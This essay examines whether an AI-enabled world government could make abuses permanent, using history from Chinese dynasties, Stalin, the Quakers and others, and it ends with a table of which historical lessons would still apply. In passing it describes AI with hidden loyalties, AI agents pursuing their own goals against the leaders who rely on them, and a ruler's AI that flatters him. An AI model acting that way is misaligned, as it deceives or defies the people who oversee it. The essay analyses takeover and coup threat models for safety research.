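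Pines thinks this belief shaped what people did whenever a dynasty fell. A warlord who held one province claimed the whole realm, because ruling only part of it gave him no lasting legitimacy. His rivals did the same, so they fought until one of them won. Peasant rebels wanted a better emperor and hardly ever wanted to abolish the position. On this account, even rebellions helped to preserve the empire, because each one removed a failing dynasty and frightened the next.

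Geography and the steppe may explain much of this without appeal to ideas. The belief that there should be one realm also gave way in practice when armies were evenly matched. In 1005 the Song emperor made peace with the Liao, a northern dynasty, and for more than a century the two imperial families addressed each other as kin. Still, the Song never gave up the claim to a single realm, and the Mongols, who eventually conquered them, adopted it. If Pines is right, a political order can return after a complete collapse with no machine to preserve it. A world government that people thought of as the only natural order might return in the same way.

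### Rivals and their example

Alexander Yakovlev, a Soviet official, spent a year at Columbia University in the late 1950s and was later ambassador to Canada for ten years. In 1983 he took Mikhail Gorbachev, then a visiting member of the Soviet leadership, around Canadian farms, and the two talked frankly about what was wrong in the Soviet Union. Gorbachev took power two years later and made Yakovlev a chief designer of his reforms. The Soviet state had dissolved by the end of 1991.

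In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) discusses governments that try to control nearly every part of life. As he summarized the argument in Econlib (2005), such governments last only if each new generation of leaders believes in them. If future leaders are allowed to learn from freer countries, they may lose faith in the system. If they are kept away, their country falls dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so Caplan regards movement toward one as the great political danger.

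Caplan (Econlib, 2008) estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. Arbesman's curve gives an ordinary empire a 1 percent chance of lasting that long. Even if such a government were certain to emerge, Caplan's figure would make it five times as likely as a past empire to last a thousand years. His estimate therefore depends on the absence of rivals, or some new technology, making a very large difference.

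North Korea is the best objection to Caplan's dilemma. Its ruling family has passed power from father to son twice since 1948, despite bordering a far richer South Korea. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland but did not become a liberal. A family that owes its power to the regime may understand the outside world and still not want to join it.

AI could weaken the dilemma even while rivals exist. A closed country sends students abroad because it needs what foreigners know. If its own machines could do the research, it could keep up without sending anyone. But it would still need chips and machines as good as its rivals', and today their makers are spread across several countries.

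### Whether one developer could outrun the rest

Removing rivals altogether is a much larger step. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe how this might happen without anyone planning it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. They assume that developers can make AGI do what they intend. Their argument has three steps.

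1. The project that builds the first AGI decides whose instructions it follows, and by default that is the project's own board.
2. The AGI improves AI so quickly that the project soon has *superintelligence*, meaning systems far more capable than people. Researchers call such a burst of progress an *intelligence explosion*.
3. With that lead the project could build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop them from building superintelligence of their own, unless they acted quickly to prevent it.

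At that point the project would decide whether to give power back. MacAskill and Hadshar call parts of this scenario speculative, and say the outcome depends on how fast progress is, how long it continues, and how little the project needs from outsiders. A private company is the least likely to rule, because its government can monitor it and take it over. Other countries could also threaten war against a leading government, or withhold the parts needed to make chips, until it shared its AI.

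Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts in the next ten years at more than one in three. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that a single winner would follow. He argues that more intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build, and the leading developers are close together, so rivals would probably catch up before anyone pulled far ahead. AI agents might also form coalitions against any that grew too strong, as European states did against Napoleon. But he doesn't think a world of many AIs would be safe, because competition could erode the values their makers gave them.

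The one close historical case of a temporary lead in a decisive weapon is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted the United States to threaten war to force the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons. It did not, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. This is some evidence that a country with a lead may lack the will to use it. It is weaker evidence about whether such a country would be able to, because the Americans had only about fifty bombs in 1948, and using them would have meant another world war. The decision would be much easier for a project that could disarm its rivals without killing anyone.

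Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), object to the idea on institutional grounds. They note that no power in history has had uncontested economic and military dominance over the world, so the important question is how one could get it. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent that, and they see no reason why the many groups in a free society would agree to set up an institution that none of them could ever remove. This is a good argument against a world government created by agreement, but it works less well against MacAskill and Hadshar's case, in which the project has the power before anyone asks the others to agree.

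### When the ruler dies

Chinese emperors lost their thrones at a steady rate for two thousand years. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood reports work with Estate Khmaladze and Ray Brownrigg showing that half of all reigns from 221 BCE to 1911 ended within ten years. At that rate, the average reign was a little over fourteen years, so an empire that lasted 220 years changed its ruler about fifteen times.

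Each change of ruler was a chance for an abuse to end. Stalin died on 5 March 1953. By the end of the month, the Soviet government had ordered the release of about 1.2 million of its 2.5 million prisoners, and in early April Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police for Stalin, banned the torture of suspects. Beria did this because he wanted power and Stalin's cruelties were no longer useful to him, not because he was a reformer by temperament. A change of ruler can also end humane laws, as it ended Tsunayoshi's.

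AI could remove this limit by speeding up medicine until a ruler could live for centuries, or by making his survival unnecessary. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in 2022 that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to run institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument starts from the fact that software can be copied exactly, so a ruler could store many copies of an AI that held his goals, compare them regularly, and restore any that had changed. Past heirs, courts and priesthoods had no exact copy of their founder's mind to check themselves against. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) lists such institutions among several ways the next decades might determine the distant future.

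American law shows how a preserved mind could prevent reform. The Constitution has forbidden "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791. A 1790 federal law punished theft with up to 39 lashes, so the men who adopted the ban did not think it covered whipping. In 1968 a federal appeals court held that it did. The text was the same, but different judges were interpreting it. An AI court that faithfully held the views of 1791 would have continued to allow whipping.

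The best objection is that a governing AI's goals may drift as it learns. An exact copy of a mind stays the same only while nobody runs it, and an AI has to learn in order to govern. People's values seem to rest on habits and intuitions that experience gradually alters, and AI minds may be similar. The AI's operators could restore the old copy, but that copy would know nothing of what had happened since it was made. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect a designer to be able to keep an AI's goals stable as it learns, but nobody has had the chance to test that over even one human lifetime.

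### Soldiers, supporters and taxpayers

On 26 February 1917, by the Russian calendar, soldiers in Petrograd fired on crowds protesting against bread shortages and the war. The next morning, men of the Volynsky regiment refused to fire again and shot their commander. By evening tens of thousands of soldiers had joined them, and three days later the tsar abdicated. Even the strongest ruler needs thousands of people to carry out his orders, and those people can refuse.

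*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection. If machines can do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a small group no longer needs many people's help to seize or hold power. The paper warns about AI built to be loyal only to a leader, AI with loyalties hidden from its other users, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful systems. Its proposed remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, inspecting them for hidden loyalties, and giving several parties access to the same capabilities.

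A ruler also needs supporters, and the number he needs affects how he treats everyone else. Goldstein and Salib explain this with *selectorate theory*, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A ruler who has to give each necessary supporter something worth 10 coins can hand out the coins, or he can spend 500 on a road that is worth 10 to everybody. With 20 supporters the coins cost 200, so he doesn't build the road. With 60 they cost 600, so he builds it. Goldstein and Salib use the theory to argue that democracies, whose leaders need millions of supporters, will go on providing public goods in the far future. The theory also implies that a ruler with machine soldiers and clerks, who needs no supporters, has no reason to pay for either the coins or the road.

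Taxes protected people in a similar way. If Finley and Koyama are right about the Black Death, secure rulers shielded Jewish communities largely because they expected to go on taxing them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues fear that states living on the profits of AI will have little reason to represent citizens whose work they no longer need. Goldstein and Salib reply that this argument borrows from studies of Gulf oil states, where the government owns the oil and needs few people to sell it. They argue that if many citizens own the AI, a government that taxes it will still depend on those citizens, who could refuse to pay or shut down production. They are right about that kind of economy, but their reply does not apply to a single authority that owned the AI itself, which would resemble an oil state without foreign customers.

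However, machines might make forced labour pointless. Korean landowners gave up many of their slaves when sharecroppers became cheaper, and a ruler whose robots farm better than any serf has no economic reason to keep serfs. This would not affect cruelties that never depended on profit, such as persecution. Some AI systems might also be able to suffer, a possibility MacAskill and Hadshar allow for when they list "digital minds" among those whom no electorate represents. If so, the demand for workers who cannot leave might shift to those systems.

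Goldstein and Salib also argue that AI soldiers may not obey. AI agents may have their own goals and come into conflict with the leaders who rely on them. If the agents are poor, they may demand a share of the wealth, as poor citizens did before they got the vote. New technology could also give ordinary people powerful weapons, so leaders might have more to fear from revolt than they do now.

This is a serious objection to the idea that a ruler's hold would be permanent, but a weaker hold would not necessarily help his subjects. Rome's emperors depended on the Praetorian Guard, and in 193 the Guard murdered one emperor and sold the throne to the highest bidder. The Guard was a check on emperors, but it used that power to get paid, and slaves and provincials gained nothing.

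### What a ruler can find out

In 1958 Chinese officials competed to report huge harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain when the true figure was about 200 million. Collectors took grain from the villages based on these reports, and the country kept exporting it. Between 15 and 45 million people died in the famine that followed.

Rulers' ignorance also protected people. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and some 180,000 informers in 1989, together roughly one for every sixty inhabitants, but they still could not monitor most conversations because each one needed a human listener. In earlier empires, a household could escape taxes or military service for generations because no clerk had recorded it. With AI, a state could read every letter and listen to every call. AI could also have given Mao an accurate count of the grain. Better information would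 therefore make it harder to escape bad government, but it would also remove one cause of disaster under a ruler who wished his people well.

It is disputed how much AI would improve a central planner's information. Goldstein and Salib argue that market prices both gather what many people know and draw out knowledge that people could not have put into words. A shopper may not know what she would give up for a warmer coat until she sees the price. Soviet planners used labour and capital badly partly because they lacked both kinds of knowledge. Better computers help with the gathering, but a planner who has abolished market choices cannot observe them. On this argument, an AI planner would probably run a poorer economy than markets would.

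That objection matters less for cruelty than for wealth, because a government can find out that a woman went to a forbidden church without knowing what coat she would buy. A government with no rivals can also survive being poor.

The famine suggests that a truthful AI would help only if the ruler were willing to listen. In the summer of 1959 Marshal Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, told Mao that the campaign was going badly wrong. Mao dismissed him and began purging people who agreed with him, and the famine got worse. A ruler who can choose how his AI speaks to him may well make it flatter him.

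### Children who disagree with their parents

Around 1700 most of the leading men in the Philadelphia Quakers' governing meeting owned slaves. The meeting disowned Benjamin Lay in 1738 for his attacks on slaveholders. In 1776 it decided to expel members who still owned slaves. No foreign power forced the change. Critics persuaded some Quakers, the older slaveholding leaders died, and their replacements had grown up hearing the argument against slavery.

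A government with advanced AI could interfere with each part of that process. It could control what every child is taught and silence every critic like Benjamin Lay. MacAskill adds that rulers may not need to persuade anyone, because they could choose the values of those who come next. If AI systems come to do most of the work and make most of the decisions, whoever builds them would decide what most of the population believes.

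Hanson doubts that a lasting institution is enough to freeze values, and has more recently worried about one that lasts while the values around it decay. In *Beware Competent World Govt* (Overcoming Bias), he admits that this danger comes partly from his own invention, *futarchy*, in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to reach them. He thinks existing governments are too clumsy to run the world for long, but that a world futarchy might be competent enough. If its goal were to preserve itself and keep residents pleased, it could be very good at preventing rivals while its culture drifted toward extinction.

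*Dangers of Competent Governance*, published on Overcoming Bias, argues that weak government may be a main reason societies had to compete, and that this competition weeded out harmful customs. Where governments differ, those that pursue better goals will do well and eventually replace the others. A single government for everyone removes the variety this process needs.

Hanson means customs that harm a society's survival, which a cruel custom may not do. Goldstein and Salib address moral change itself. They argue that people can avoid being persuaded only by keeping away from others, which puts them at a disadvantage. A prophet who retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs may die there with nobody to carry them on. If open debate favours truth, groups that take part should gain on groups that hide. But this argument requires competing groups, and a world authority could avoid every argument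 without losing power. On this point, their case for optimism is also a reason to fear a single ruler.

Their argument does not depend much on moral progress. They say markets can serve people's preferences even when buyers and sellers are selfish. They add that this measures welfare by satisfied preferences, and that a lock-in of values would be more worrying on other theories of what is good for people. But the history of slavery is a problem for their argument even if welfare is measured by satisfied preferences, because slave markets served the preferences of buyers and sellers and ignored those of the enslaved people, who had no money to express them.

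### A humane ruler with the same powers

With AI officials, Ashoka could have watched every court and slaughterhouse at once, and his rules might have lasted as long as he hoped. This is the strongest form of the argument from order. Slaves, wives and farm animals, who gained little from borders, would gain most from a good law that nobody could evade.

In the earlier calculation, one emperor in five wanted to end an abuse, and a lasting reform took 400 years on average. If AI made every order effective and permanent, and rulers still changed every twenty years, the average wait would fall to 100 years.

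But the same AI could keep the first ruler to hold such power in place permanently, so he alone would decide whether the abuse ended. There is a 20 percent chance that he ends it at once and an 80 percent chance that he never does. Over 10,000 years, that averages 8,000 years of abuse, compared with about 400 under the old, inefficient emperors. If a permanent ruler who began by continuing the abuse had a 5 percent chance of changing his mind in each century, the average would be about 1,600 years, still four times as long as under the emperors.

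Goldstein and Salib give a similar example, in which a small group with good morals considers seizing power to steer society. The group has a 20 percent chance of success, and if it succeeds it would achieve 50 percent of the best possible future. Ordinary liberal institutions would certainly achieve 45 percent. The coup's expected value is only 10 percent, so it is a much worse choice even for people who share the group's morals. The example assumes that a failed coup is worth nothing and that liberal institutions are quite good. Both assumptions favour Goldstein and Salib's conclusion, but it would still hold if they were much weaker.

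If a good ruler could make his laws permanent, his blind spots would last as long as the laws. Ashoka's edicts told people to treat their slaves properly but did not abolish slavery, so if he had been able to fix them forever, India would still have slavery. Every generation that is confident in its own values faces the same problem, unless what it makes permanent is the ability of later people to revise its decisions.

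### Keeping variety inside one order

Bostrom answers much of this by arguing that a singleton could still contain many different societies, let them try different laws, and let people move between them. The authority might limit itself to preventing war and keeping borders open. Someone persecuted in one society could move to another, as Bayle did when he went to Rotterdam, and no society would need an army.

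Past rulers who granted freedoms such as the right to leave often took them back. Russian peasants lost their right to leave their landlords once Moscow controlled the places they might have gone to. Massachusetts had ended slavery, but the United States still sent people who had escaped to Boston back into slavery. If an AI can enforce a tyrant's rules for ever, it can also enforce a rule that anyone may leave, even against the authority that set it up. Whether anybody would write that rule depends on who holds power and whether they trust the judgment of future people more than their own.

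If the first AGI project might become a world government, MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer that governments run it rather than a company, and that several democracies share control so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. They would give each country a fixed share of the votes, because allocating votes by population would reward whichever country created new citizens fastest, and AI could make citizens very quickly. They also want countries outside the project to get large benefits and credible promises that it will respect their independence.

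They do not favour including every country. They note that going from one dictator to an electorate of 100 million multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while extending the electorate to the whole world multiplies it by less than a hundred. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. This is their least comfortable argument, because most of humanity would have to accept rulers it did not choose on the ground that it might choose worse ones.

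The proposal with the clearest historical record is to make the arrangement temporary. Its model is Intelsat, an international body for communications satellites, which began under interim rules in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. Rome's experience was worse. By custom a Roman dictator held office for six months at most, but Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BCE and for life two years later, and his rule ended only when he was assassinated. Intelsat's members kept their own governments and could have left. An interim world government would need an outside power strong enough to make it step down.

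### Which lessons transfer

If several powers have advanced AI and none can dominate the rest, most of the historical findings still apply, though surveillance and machine soldiers would make each government harder to overthrow. The table covers the other case, in which one authority has no rivals and its AI does what that authority intends. A lesson *transfers* if it still holds, *weakens* if its cause is now weaker, and *reverses* if the same facts would now have the opposite result.

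| Lesson from past states | Under an AI-enabled singleton | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler can nearly end war between provinces | Transfers, and grows stronger | No frontier, and machines to disarm everyone |
| Empires collapse, with enormous loss of life | Weakens | Fewer causes of collapse, though perhaps some new ones |
| Rivalry pushes states into profitable cruelties | Weakens | No rival gains when the ruler gives one up |
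| Forced labour lasts while owners need workers | Weakens for people | Machines do the work, but some machines might themselves suffer |
| Decrees fail against customs that families share | Weakens | The ruler can watch every household, though he may not change what people want |
| Secure rulers protect minorities they can tax | Weakens | He no longer needs their taxes |
| Fugitives and critics can find a refuge abroad | Weakens to nothing, unless the order keeps refuges inside it | There is no abroad |
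| Foreign pressure helps to end old abuses | Weakens to nothing | There are no foreigners |
| A tyrant's death gives his victims a chance | Reverses | His AI carries on after him, or he does not die |
| A humane ruler's reforms fade after him | Reverses | The same AI preserves them, along with his mistakes |
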